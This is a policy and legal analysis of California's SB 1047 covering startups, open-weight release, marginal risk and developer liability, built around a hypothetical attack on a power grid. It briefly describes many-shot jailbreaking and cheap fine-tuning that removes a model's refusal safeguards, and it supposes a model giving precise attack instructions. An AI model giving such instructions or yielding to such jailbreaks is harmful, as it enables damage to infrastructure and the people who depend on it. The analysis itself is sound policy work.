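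So Wiener was right about nearly all startups but wrong to say that none could be covered. The bill did not exempt young companies or those without revenue.

### What Andreessen Horowitz got right about the July text

Andreessen Horowitz wrote its letter on August 2, when the bill's text set no minimum cost for fine-tuning. Two weeks earlier, the law firm Orrick (2024) had described the fine-tuning test as 3 x 10^25 operations, with no dollar figure. The bill would still not have covered the $12 million fine-tuner at first, because the company bought less than a third of that compute.

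The bill could have burdened startups from 2027, when the planned Frontier Model Division would have gained the power to change the compute threshold for fine-tuning. If it had set the threshold at 10^24 operations, any company that spent more than about $1.4 million on fine-tuning a covered model would have become a developer with the full set of duties. Both fine-tuners in the table would have been included.

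This worry was plausible. In its June analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that evidence might later show how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe, and it gave the Division the power to adjust the threshold accordingly. The Division would have had to target the models that posed the greatest risk, but a finding that cheap fine-tuning was dangerous would have lowered the threshold towards small companies.

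Andreessen Horowitz was therefore correct that the bill applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Wiener had claimed in his letter that "only models that cost over $100 million to train are covered", although he acknowledged elsewhere in it that very large fine-tuning jobs were covered too. The committee also said that only the legislature could change the $100 million limit, which was true for new models but did not protect fine-tuners.

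The firm overstated the bill's reach when it wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Modifying a model created a derivative, but the modifier became a developer only if the work exceeded the fine-tuning threshold.

The August amendments fixed most of the real problem. No agency could lower the $10 million minimum, so the company spending $2 million on fine-tuning was safe unless the legislature passed another law. The company spending $12 million was less secure, because the Government Operations Agency could still have set the compute threshold below that company's 8.6 x 10^24 operations.

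Andreessen Horowitz also compared the thresholds to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. The comparison fits a limit on compute alone, but it fits SB 1047's rule on newly trained models poorly, because that rule also set a $100 million minimum on training cost. More startups would have come under the rule only by spending more on training, which the best-funded ones might well have done.

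### Effects on companies the law didn't cover

A law can hurt companies that have no duties under it, and much of the argument about startups concerned this indirect harm. In Fortune, Li (2024) argued that the bill would harm universities, the public sector and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the largest companies.

Li feared that programmers would hesitate to build on models that somebody might delete, and Andreessen Horowitz warned that startups could suddenly lose a model if the Attorney General had it shut down. The July text let a court order shutdown or deletion, but only after harm had occurred or when there was an imminent risk of it. Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the shutdown duty did not apply to open models outside the developer's control, and the final text made this clear.

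The developer does control a rented model, and if it shut the model down, the app company's product would stop working. The final text required developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, but it gave ordinary business customers no such protection. This risk is real but not new, since a company that rents a model already relies on the owner to keep offering it. A startup could reduce the risk by making its product work with a second model.

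Developers' caution was the more likely threat to access. Because the original developer kept responsibilities for some fine-tuned copies, it might have refused to let the $12 million fine-tuner work on its model, or charged it more. The same caution raises the larger question of whether developers would still have published open weights. An earlier version of the bill offered small customers some help by requiring developers and cloud providers to publish uniform prices. Lawmakers removed the rule in August after startups and larger companies complained of unintended consequences, according to Calvin.

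Li also worried that developers would "pull back and act defensively", since "budding coders and entrepreneurs" cannot foresee every use of a model. This is wrong about the bill's direct effect, because budding coders don't spend $100 million on training a model. The worry is fairer when applied to confusion about the bill, since founders who hear that it might bankrupt them may pay a lawyer to check.

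Some of the companies would have needed much more legal advice than others. Y Combinator thought that courts could apply the bill "to even pedestrian software", and Andreessen Horowitz complained that its definition of AI used undefined words such as "outputs" and "influence". The definition was broad, but Wiener pointed out that software also had to pass the compute and cost thresholds, so the app company could have confirmed that the bill didn't cover it by checking that it had trained no models. The $150 million company would have had much more trouble with vague terms such as "unreasonable risk", and that objection still holds after all the amendments. Companies close to a threshold would also have needed to document their costs carefully.

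Li added that universities would fall under the bill if governments gave them enough money to train large models. That could have happened to a private university but arguably not to the University of California, because the bill's definition of "person" ended with "any other nongovernmental organization". The bill also planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but those provisions would have taken effect only once lawmakers funded them in a budget. Supporters could fairly cite CalCompute as a sign of good intentions, but not as compensation for any burden.

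### Compliance costs and the regulatory moat

Regulation often takes a larger share of a small company's budget than of a big one's. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that the protocol, testing, audits and lawyers cost $5 million a year. That is 3.3 percent of the $150 million company's training budget, but 0.5 percent of a rival's $1 billion training budget. Andreessen Horowitz warned that big companies had "armies of lawyers" while startups would have to hire expensive outside counsel, and the committee denied that the bill created "exorbitant costs for startups", but neither gave an estimate.

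The law professor Mark Lemley made the same point in an interview with Stanford Law School, *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?*, saying that "the Googles of the world" could set up compliance systems much more easily than startups could. Chamber of Progress added in *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* that new developers would have to invest in compliance before they knew whether their product was viable. Much of the page's criticism concerns the safety certification and perjury clause that lawmakers later removed, but the argument about timing still applied to the final text because several duties began before training.

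Some opponents went further and called the bill a regulatory moat, meaning rules that protect established companies by keeping new ones out. Chamber of Progress quotes the group Freedom with AI, which saw "a play for regulatory capture by the big corps".

Google and Meta raised objections with Wiener, OpenAI wanted the federal government to take the lead, and The Markup (2024) described the tech giants as vocal opponents. This is good evidence that the large companies had not designed the bill to shut out competitors, but much weaker evidence that it would not have had that effect.

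A company opposes a rule if it expects to lose more than it gains. Imagine that compliance costs an established lab $20 million a year and discourages a newcomer that would have taken $5 million of its profits. The lab is $15 million worse off, so it lobbies against the rule even though the rule keeps the newcomer out. Large companies may also have disliked the prospect of lawsuits or fifty different state laws, whatever the effect on their rivals. Fortune noted that some of the bill's critics had earlier called for regulation of AI, so opposing this bill didn't mean opposing every rule that might favour them.

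One clause in the final text gave the moat argument some support. Courts would have compared a developer's protocol with those of similar companies, so the richest labs could have raised the standard for everyone by spending more on safety. That comparison was only one of several factors courts would have weighed, and the bill called for security measures "appropriate in light of the risks", which left room for a cheaper approach to a less dangerous model. Even so, a cautious newcomer would probably have copied the leading labs.

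Anthropic, which would have had to comply, concluded in August that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs. That suggests the duties were feasible for a company of Anthropic's size. They wouldn't necessarily have been easy for the $150 million company, since Anthropic had billions of dollars in backing and already had a safety policy.

Fortune listed various AI startups among the bill's supporters, along with Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion. A business that builds products on other companies' models has little to fear from duties on the makers of those models, unless the duties make the models scarcer or more expensive. The moat argument is therefore strongest for a few well-funded newcomers. It applies to the other three companies only if the bill would have raised the prices they pay for models or limited their choice of models.

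### Would companies or investors have left California?

Y Combinator predicted in its letter that companies outside the state would escape the burden, "creating a massive incentive to move this innovation out of California". Wiener replied that the bill, like California's privacy law, applied to any developer doing business in the state, wherever it was headquartered. A company that moved to Texas but kept its Californian customers would still have been covered.

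The final text defined a developer by what it trained, without mentioning a place or doing business in California. Andreessen Horowitz had noted the same about the July text and concluded that courts would not apply the law to conduct outside the state, so companies could avoid it by leaving. How far a state's law can reach is a separate legal question, but even on the firm's reading, a company that offered its model to Californians would probably have had to obey the rules on release. Moving might have spared it some duties before training, but to escape the law completely it would have had to give up the very large California market.

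A company would more plausibly respond by withholding a product than by moving an office. Andreessen Horowitz noted that Apple and Meta had held back AI products from the European Union because of its regulations. The Apple example is a poor match because the law at issue, the Digital Markets Act, deals with competition, but it does show that a large company will sometimes delay a release in a rich market.

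The firm's other evidence was about California's business climate. The state ranked ninth for new tech businesses in 2023, and San Francisco and San Jose lost tech jobs between 2022 and 2023. Those figures predate the bill, so they can't show what it would have done. Wiener's evidence, San Francisco's recovery under strict privacy and climate laws, was no better. It shows that regulation had not ruined the city, but the city might have grown faster without those laws.

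The National Venture Capital Association wrote in August that more than 4,200 Californian AI startups had raised money since 2020 (NVCA 2024), and in September it asked Newsom for a veto. Hardly any of those startups could have afforded to train a covered model. But venture capital depends on the few companies that become very large, so investors might have cared about rules that applied only after a company succeeded. A company able to spend $150 million on a single training run could probably absorb a few million dollars in compliance costs, so the bill would have been a modest deterrent to investment unless the legal risk was much greater than the penalties suggest.

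SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, is a poor test of these predictions. It is narrower, and the $150 million company, if it earned little, would have fallen below the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer. A few million dollars in compliance costs would also be very hard to detect in investment figures during a worldwide AI boom.

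## Would open-weight release have survived? A large model published for download

Most of the startups that worried about SB 1047 would never have trained a covered model, but they feared that larger companies would stop giving models away. In July 2024, Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, which was then by far the most powerful open-weight model, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. The newsletter quotes an essay in which Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave commercial reasons for publishing technology. He said, for example, that Meta had saved billions of dollars because suppliers standardised on hardware designs it had given away.

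Llama 3.1 405B used 38 percent of the bill's compute threshold. Suppose its developer wants to publish the weights of a successor that takes 1.2 x 10^26 operations to train, about three times as many. At $2 a chip-hour, the computing would cost about $167 million, so the successor would be a covered model.

The bill's final text neither banned open-weight release nor exempted it. Unmodified copies of a covered model counted as "covered model derivatives", so every downloaded copy would have been a derivative. The developer's legal position would therefore have depended on which duties extended to derivatives it didn't control.

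| Duty in the final text | Did it cover copies outside the developer's control? | Effect on an open release |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the model against theft and misuse | No | Little left to do after publication |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | No | Applies only to copies the developer still runs |
| Report safety incidents | No | Much narrower after publication |
| Test the model, allowing for later modification | Yes | Feasible, but harder than for a closed model |
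| Make the model's actions traceable to it | Yes | Feasible in part |
| Put safeguards in place | Yes | Very hard if the model is dangerous without them |
| Don't release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Decides whether publication is legal |

### Duties that mostly ended at publication

Representative Lofgren warned in a letter of August 7, published by House Science Committee Democrats, that "kill switches" would ruin the businesses that grow up around AI models. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, replied four days later that the shutdown duty ended once a model left the developer's possession, such as by being open-sourced. The July text left some doubt about this, although it counted a downloaded copy as a derivative, and its limit on the shutdown duty applied to derivatives. The August amendments removed the doubt.

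Andreessen Horowitz argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch much as they exploit backdoors in encryption. That is a fair worry about a developer's own servers, but the final text didn't require a developer to build anything into the published file, so neither hackers nor the developer could have used a kill switch to shut down a startup's own copy.

The bill's shutdown requirement was easier on open models than on closed ones. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi, a supporter of the bill, called this a special exemption from an important safety requirement. He thought it was good news for open developers but might be a serious problem for the world. A year later, lawmakers working on SB 53 asked less of all developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes an amendment that would only require developers to disclose whether they could shut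 down a model under their control.

The security duty was strictest before release, when the developer had to protect the weights even from well-funded attackers. This made sense even for weights meant for publication, because the developer couldn't know whether publishing them was safe until it had tested the finished model. Brooks (2024) was then head of public policy at Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. In *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks read this duty as an order to stop strangers from misusing or modifying published models. The clause was narrower, calling for reasonable cybersecurity protections and covering only those derivatives "controlled by the developer".

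The developer might have had to keep its protocol and test records forever. The bill required keeping them for as long as the model was available to the public, plus five years, and published weights can stay available indefinitely. Storing documents is cheap, but the yearly audits, for which the text set no end date, would have cost more.

### Testing and safeguards for copies nobody controls

The bill required the developer to explain in detail how its testing dealt with "post-training modifications", which it defined as changes to a model's capabilities by any means, including fine-tuning, connecting the model to tools or data, and removing its safeguards. Testers could take safeguards into account "as appropriate". This would have helped a company that sells access to its model, because its safeguards stay in place. A developer that publishes its model would have had to assume that somebody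 would remove the safeguards, and test the model without them.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that build or host open AI, objected on August 8 to the requirement that developers identify tests that would give reasonable assurance about derivatives. They compared it to asking the maker of a word processor to assure that nobody would use it to write a ransom note. Amendments a week later replaced the requirement with one for a testing procedure that "takes reasonable care" to evaluate the risk.

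OpenAI has since shown that such testing is practical. Before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the larger one to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and was at most slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models.

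Traceability is harder to reconcile with open release. Brooks argued that it would require a level of surveillance that open release rules out, and compared it to making a paper company monitor what its customers print. But the bill required only reasonable care, "to the extent reasonably possible". A developer could have published a way to recognise its model's output, and probably wouldn't have had to track its users.

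The duty to put safeguards in place would have been the main obstacle to open-weight release. Much of a current model's safety comes from training it to refuse certain requests, and cheap fine-tuning can undo that training. A company that sells access to its model can also screen requests, close suspicious accounts and quickly fix weaknesses, but it can do none of this for copies on other people's computers.

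A developer may do better by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to put the knowledge back, although they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. They were nearly sixty times smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, so the method is promising but not yet a way to comply.

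Whether the developer can publish the successor therefore depends on what the model can do after somebody strips its safeguards. The developer can publish it if it still offers no real help towards a critical harm. If it offers a lot of help, reasonable care probably can't reduce the risk of publication far enough, and the ban on release applies. Even then, the developer might be allowed to offer the same model through a monitored service.

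So Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill favoured closed models, at least where a model is dangerous. In its letter, the firm argued this partly on the grounds that a planned advisory committee on open-source AI could only add to the burdens on open models. The final bill omitted that committee and instead gave the open-source community one of the nine seats on the Board of Frontier Models.

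For a model between these two cases, the developer would have had to make a judgement and perhaps defend it in court. A court would have compared its protocol with those of companies with similarly powerful models, and closed companies can list safeguards that an open developer doesn't have. The Attorney General would also have had more reason to act early, because a judge can order a company to switch off a service but can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

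### A drafting slip in the definition of a derivative

The final definition of a derivative contains an error that affects these altered copies. Read literally, it covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost between $10 million and about $42 million, assuming $2 a chip-hour, so a criminal who spends a few hundred dollars removing a model's safeguards has not made a derivative. The June text, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarised it, had no $10 million minimum.

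On that reading, the duty to safeguard derivatives would not have covered the copies both sides were arguing about. That would have answered much of the critics' case, but it would also have removed much of what supporters wanted from the bill. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi had discussed ending a developer's responsibility as soon as anyone fine-tuned its model. He thought this was very similar to having no rules on open models, because a developer could add crippling precautions that anybody could easily undo.

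The literal reading wouldn't have freed the developer completely. It still had to account in its testing for modifications, whatever they cost. The ban on release also covered the risk that the original model would "materially enable" a critical harm, and publishing weights that a criminal then altered could count as doing so. A cheaply fine-tuned copy might also have counted as a derivative if somebody built it into a larger program, because the bill separately listed copies "combined with other software".

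The slip probably dates from August, when lawmakers added the $10 million minimum to the rule on who becomes a developer. Calvin explains that the minimum was meant to spare people doing small fine-tuning jobs, and that the original developer would still be liable if its model materially enabled a malicious actor's version. A court might well have followed that purpose over the literal words, since the bill's closing sections, in AGORA's copy, required courts to read it liberally "to effectuate its purposes".

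Lawyers and advocates on both sides seem to have missed the problem. Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), a law firm, repeated the definition without comment. Inside Global Tech reversed the compute limit, writing that fine-tuned derivatives needed at least 3 x 10^25 operations. Zvi and Brooks disagreed about the bill's merits, but both assumed that the original developer was responsible for fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. Companies would presumably have made the same assumption in their planning.

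### Would developers have stopped publishing?

Lofgren thought developers' "natural response" would be to stop releasing open models. Brooks agreed, and blamed the bill's "reasonable" and "appropriate" standards, whose meaning a developer might learn only at trial. Understanding AI plausibly argued that if a law has several possible readings and some carry millions of dollars of liability, a good lawyer will advise the client to be cautious, which for Meta would mean not publishing covered models.

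For the successor, the maximum civil penalty for a first violation would have been about $17 million, which Meta could afford, and it would have applied only after harm or at imminent risk of it. Damages after a catastrophe could be far larger, but ordinary law already exposed a careless developer to those. The added legal risk was real but smaller than the critics implied. But an open developer earns little directly from a release, so even a modest risk might have stopped one.

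The final text required only reasonable care, and its $500 million figure applied only to certain kinds of harm. Brooks overstated this duty, describing it as a guarantee that nobody could misuse a model to cause $500 million in economic losses, even after spending $10 million to modify it.

If developers had stopped publishing large models, research would have suffered, but less than Fei-Fei Li warned. CalChamber (2024) quoted her as saying that restrictions on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI, because students learn by studying open-weight models. But Llama 3.1 405B and every other model below the thresholds would have stayed online. Zvi added that most academic work doesn't use frontier models anyway, because they cost too much to run. Safety research on the strongest models would have suffered most, since, as Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face pointed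 out, outsiders can test an open model's capabilities and risks more easily.

The argument about competition is stronger. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, told an audience at Y Combinator that open-weight models let "more small players" bring their ideas to market. Understanding AI warned of a split market, with powerful models available only from their owners and much weaker ones free to download. Businesses that needed a top model would then have had to accept the prices and terms set by a few companies.

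Supporters replied that the bill would hold back only dangerous models. Zvi told Understanding AI that if the bill stopped a release, "that's a sign that they should have been stopped". This describes the rule accurately, but cautious companies would also have withheld some harmless models because they were unsure whether the rule allowed their release.

Understanding AI itself objected that useful things can also be dangerous. A criminal can turn a truck into a bomb, but trucks are still legal. Similarly, a model that helps attackers find weaknesses in software may help defenders even more. The bill left some room for this argument because it banned release only if the risk was "unreasonable", but it is hard to guess how much weight a court would have given a model's benefits.

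The supporters' best argument is that publication can't be undone. A developer that waits six months and finds no danger can still publish, six months late. If it publishes first and somebody later finds a danger, it can do almost nothing. This is a good reason to test a model before release, but a much weaker reason to hold it back indefinitely because a test was inconclusive.

In Accountable AI's *SB 1047*, Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, called the possible chill on open models "the more serious concern" about the bill and agreed with Meta that publishing weights spreads power more widely. He still supported the bill. Its conditions seemed reasonable to him once the shutdown duty applied only to the developer's own copies and people who modified a model had no duties until they spent $10 million.

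### Marginal risk

Lofgren wrote that current evidence did not justify such precautions, and cited two works from 2024. The first, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, argues that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines and books. As an invented example, if 10 people in 100 could complete a dangerous task with a search engine and 12 could with a published model, the model's marginal risk is the extra 2 in 100, even if it answers every question they ask.

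Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for measuring the risk that open models add. A researcher names a specific threat, estimates how serious it is without open models, and looks at existing defences. The researcher then gathers evidence of what open models add, assesses how easily people could defend against the added risk, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. The team checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found that most had left some out, so the research couldn't establish how much risk open models added.

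The second work was a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications. The NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, but monitor them, collect evidence and be ready to act. It found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were needed or that they would never be needed.

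Both works are evidence against a ban on open-weight models, and Lofgren fairly used them as such, but they are weaker evidence against SB 1047. They assess the models of early 2024, all of which were below the bill's threshold, and they call for better evidence. The bill would have produced some by requiring developers to test larger models and record the results.

The bill's exclusion for information that people could reasonably find elsewhere was a partial test of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues would have let a developer point to anything already available, including closed models. The bill would have let a developer point to a model below the threshold, but not to another covered model, even one that gave the same information to millions of customers.

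Later work supports judging each model separately. OpenAI tested gpt-oss and found that it added little danger beyond that of the models people could already download in August 2025. Tests of a much stronger model could give a different result.

### Meta's retreat and the rise of Chinese models

Meta became more cautious about open releases without the law. In April 2025 it published two Llama 4 models but held back the largest, Behemoth, which it said was still in training. Meta's figures for Behemoth imply about 5 x 10^25 operations under the six-operations rule, half the bill's threshold. That July, Zuckerberg wrote in *Personal Superintelligence* (2025) that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", and gave safety as a reason.

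Supporters can fairly cite this as a sign that people inside the industry also saw a case for testing before release. It also weakens the prediction that a safety law would be what ended open release at the frontier, since the company with the most to lose from SB 1047 pulled back from open release after the bill had failed. But critics can fairly argue that if a developer is already unsure about publishing a model, a new legal duty could lead it to decide against release.

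Chinese companies have since taken the lead in open-weight models, and their best ones are only some months behind the strongest closed models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, an article on the cybersecurity news site The Record, covers a report by the Republican chairs of two House committees. According to the report, American startups and large companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Its examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairs call this a security risk and want the US to build up its own open models.

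The critics were right that businesses badly want models they can download and change, and that they will look abroad for them. Brooks predicted that SB 1047 would leave the United States dependent on a handful of firms selling paywalled AI. Instead, the country came to depend on free Chinese models without SB 1047. Had it become law, the bill might have sped up that shift by raising costs for American developers above the threshold.

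The bill also would have done little about the Chinese models themselves. Training DeepSeek-V3 used about 3 percent of the bill's compute threshold. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2025, used about the same share, judging by its 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Startups could have kept using both models, which makes the warnings about research and small business look exaggerated, but attackers could have used them too.

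These models also change the marginal risk of an American release. If a Chinese model below the threshold already provides certain dangerous information, the bill's exclusion would have covered the same information from the successor, and keeping the successor's weights private would have protected nobody. Withholding the weights would have helped only with capabilities the free models lack. With the best open models some months behind, that might have given defenders a few months to prepare.

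## Should a developer answer for misuse? An attack on a power grid

A criminal can misuse a model even if its developer keeps the weights private. Suppose someone pays for ordinary access to a covered model on its developer's servers and asks how to break into the control systems of a California electricity company. The model gives precise instructions that work. The attack destroys $600 million of transformers and other equipment but injures nobody. The criminal almost certainly can't pay for the damage. Opponents of SB 1047 thought the developer shouldn't be held responsible for it.

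### Does the attack count as a critical harm?

The damage exceeds the bill's $500 million minimum for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The model also gave "precise instructions", which the final text, in AGORA's copy, required if a model didn't carry out the attack itself. The June text had no such requirement, so general lessons in hacking might have been enough. Damage from a series of attacks could be added together, so three attacks that each caused $200 million in damage would also have qualified. The infrastructure had to be vital to safety or the economy "in the state", so an attack on the Texas grid, which is largely separate from California's, would have counted only as some other harm of comparable gravity, if at all.

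Because the criminal carried out the attack, the Attorney General would have had to show that the model "materially enabled" the damage. The bill didn't define this phrase, but "materially" must at least rule out trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in a ransom note. A court could have decided that any substantial help was enough, even if the criminal might have succeeded without it. Or it could have applied California's usual causation rule, under which conduct normally isn't a cause if the same harm would have happened anyway.

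The choice of rule matters when a model helps only somewhat. Suppose that of 100 similar criminals, 10 would succeed with the model and 2 without it. Eight of the ten successes depend on the model, so a court could conclude that the attack in question probably did too. If 8 would have succeeded without the model, only two of the ten successes depend on it, and the usual rule would probably clear the developer even though the criminal followed the model's instructions.

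The bill's history somewhat supports the broader reading. Until June, the bill covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought this test excluded too many harms. It wrote that the bill might not cover a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator could just as easily have used a knife. Lawmakers replaced the test with a narrower exclusion for public information.

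### What the exclusions would have removed

The committee called its exclusion "imperfect". It worried that AI developers would in effect inherit some of the protection that Section 230, a federal statute, gives websites for what other people post. It also recognized that information online might have come from another advanced AI. The final wording partly addressed this by requiring that an ordinary person be able to find the information somewhere other than in a covered model. But if somebody copied a covered model's answer onto a public website, the bill left unclear whether the website counted as a separate source.

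If the equipment's manufacturer had published the same steps in an online manual, the exclusion would have applied. It probably wouldn't have applied if the steps had appeared only on a hacking forum that requires an invitation, because an ordinary person can't reasonably get into one. The case is harder if every fact is public but scattered across forty manuals and research papers, and the model picks out the relevant ones and puts them in order for this particular company. The developer would argue that the information was public, while the Attorney General would argue that the information was the finished plan, which existed nowhere else. The Attorney General's argument seems better, since assembling the plan is the hard part, but under that reading the exclusion would rarely apply when a model tailors its answer to the user.

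Another exclusion covered harm from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause the harm. The exclusion for harm unconnected to the developer's "creation, storage, use, or release" of the model would rarely have mattered, because a model has to be created before it can help anyone cause harm.

| Change to the facts | Critical harm? | Reason |
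|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Precise instructions and over $500 million of damage |
| An online manual has the same steps | No | Public information |
| Only a rival's covered model gives the same steps | Yes | Another covered model isn't a public source |
| The model explains how grids work and the criminal devises the attack | Probably not | No precise instructions |
| The criminal's own hacking software does the work and the model translates its menus | No | No material contribution |
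| The model directs that software and chooses the targets | Yes | Material contribution |
| The criminal uses weights taken from the developer's poorly protected servers | Yes | Storage counts |
| The damage is $400 million | Probably not | Below the minimum, with no mass casualties |
| The criminal bombs a substation on the model's instructions | Unclear | Not a cyberattack, but perhaps of comparable gravity |

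Even in the rows marked "yes", the developer would have been liable only if it had also broken one of its duties, such as the duty to take reasonable care. A developer that had tested the model well and built sensible safeguards could have owed nothing if an unusually clever criminal got past them.

### How American law treats other people's crimes

Courts were once reluctant to hold a careless person responsible for harm that a criminal chose to cause, because they treated the crime as an intervening act that broke the chain of causation. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a more demanding modern approach, in which third-party misuse rules out liability if the defendant could not have foreseen it.

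The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, adds an exception to the older rule. A crime doesn't excuse a careless person if the risk of that crime was one of the things that made the conduct careless. A hotel that hands a guest's room key to a stranger can't blame the burglary entirely on the burglar, because burglary is a main reason to be careful with keys. Similarly, if a developer was careless because it never checked whether its model could help hackers, the attack on the grid is what it should have guarded against. The exception wouldn't apply if the developer's only carelessness was letting the model give bad medical advice, because that has nothing to do with the attack.

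SB 1047 would have made this exception easier to apply. It defined developers' duties in terms of critical harms, including cyberattacks on infrastructure, so a developer that had neglected those duties would have struggled to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable.

The electricity company could still try to hold the developer liable under ordinary law. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability a "nebulous and pliable concept" and note that judges sometimes find an injury unforeseeable because liability seems unfair. They expect states to differ, though they think public warnings from AI experts and companies make serious misuse easier to foresee. In one of their examples, which is close to the grid case, a company releases a model without careful testing or effective safeguards, and a criminal uses it to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They find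 it plausible that the company would be liable. But their example assumes that the criminal couldn't have built or used the worm without the model, and that reasonable safeguards would have prevented this. The electricity company would have to prove something similar, and might never learn that the attacker had used AI.

A developer might also be liable for negligent entrustment, which means supplying a dangerous thing to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The usual example is lending a car to a drunk friend. A developer that rents its model to an unknown customer has no particular reason to suspect misuse. The claim would be stronger if the developer saw from its monitoring that the customer had spent a week asking how to disable the safety systems on electrical transformers, and left the account open. Even then, a court might not extend a rule about physical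 objects to an online service.

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) is an encouraging precedent for providers of general services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim that Twitter, Google and Facebook had aided a terrorist attack by letting the Islamic State use their platforms. The companies had offered the group the same services as everybody else. But the case concerned knowingly helping a crime, which is much harder to prove than carelessness, so it doesn't settle what a careless AI developer would be liable for.

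Legislators can change these rules substantially, as they have for gun makers. In *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), California's Supreme Court ruled for the company that made pistols used in a mass shooting in San Francisco, relying on a state statute that protected gun makers. The legislature repealed the statute the following year. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which blocks most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes others commit with their products. Its exceptions include negligent entrustment by sellers. In 2025 the US Supreme Court relied on the Act to reject Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson and other gun companies.

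Gun crime is easy to foresee, so foreseeability can't explain this protection. Congress chose to protect a lawful industry from the cost of other people's crimes. It could do the same for AI, but California's legislature chose roughly the opposite when it passed SB 1047.

Courts have begun to apply older law to AI companies, though mostly where the user was the person harmed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida let most of a mother's claims proceed after her 14-year-old son, who used the company's chatbots, died by suicide. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and wasn't prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling makes it harder for a developer to argue that product law can't apply to a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about the grid case, where a criminal comes between the developer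 and the victim. The ruling also only let the claims proceed, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026.

### The electric motor

Andrew Ng, a founder of the Google Brain research team, made the best-known analogy against the bill in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024). He distinguished a technology, which people can apply in many ways, from an application, which meets a particular need. An electric motor is a technology that can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. Ng concluded that governments should regulate applications, and repeated the point in a later letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*.

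This description of SB 1047 was unfair even when Ng wrote it. The text at the time concerned "hazardous capabilities", a term that lawmakers dropped in June, but the bill never covered every harmful use. A closer comparison would be a law that required motor manufacturers to take precautions only against guided bombs, and only if their motors cost over $100 million to develop.

The distinction also works less well for a chatbot than for a motor. Somebody has to build a bomb around a motor, and that person is the natural target for regulation. In the grid case, the criminal used the developer's own service. That service is an application by Ng's definition, or at least no other company supplied one. His argument is stronger if the criminal used a coding tool that another company built on the model, because that company may know its customers better than the developer does.

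Ng's other point is harder to answer. He wrote that nobody knows how to make a model that people can't adapt to harmful uses, just as nobody knows how to make such a motor. His examples included many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a prompt with examples of a chatbot complying with bad requests until the real one complies too. This is a strong objection to a law that demands a guarantee. But safeguards can be worth requiring even if they don't stop every misuse, so the objection is much weaker against the final text, which required only reasonable care.

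In a July 12 post reproduced by Fortune (2024), Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised an "excellent argument" by Ng against the bill and predicted that the bill would "essentially kill open source AI". According to VentureBeat, he wrote in September that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do. If he was right, a developer in 2024 could have said that it had no reason to expect an attack like this one, though that defence gets weaker as models get better at hacking.

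The California Chamber of Commerce wrote, in a passage quoted by the Assembly committee, that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm", and not default to a developer that could not foresee or block every conceivable use. Chamber of Progress complained that the bill forced developers to "imagine every conceivable negative outcome". But negligence law requires a defendant to foresee only the general kind of harm, not the details. A developer can know that people may use a model for hacking without imagining the particular criminal or electricity company involved.

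Blaming the criminal does not clear everyone else. A court can hold both a burglar and a careless hotel responsible for the same theft. If only the criminal is liable and has no money, the electricity company and its customers bear the $600 million loss, even if a careful developer would have prevented it.

### Anthropic's laptop

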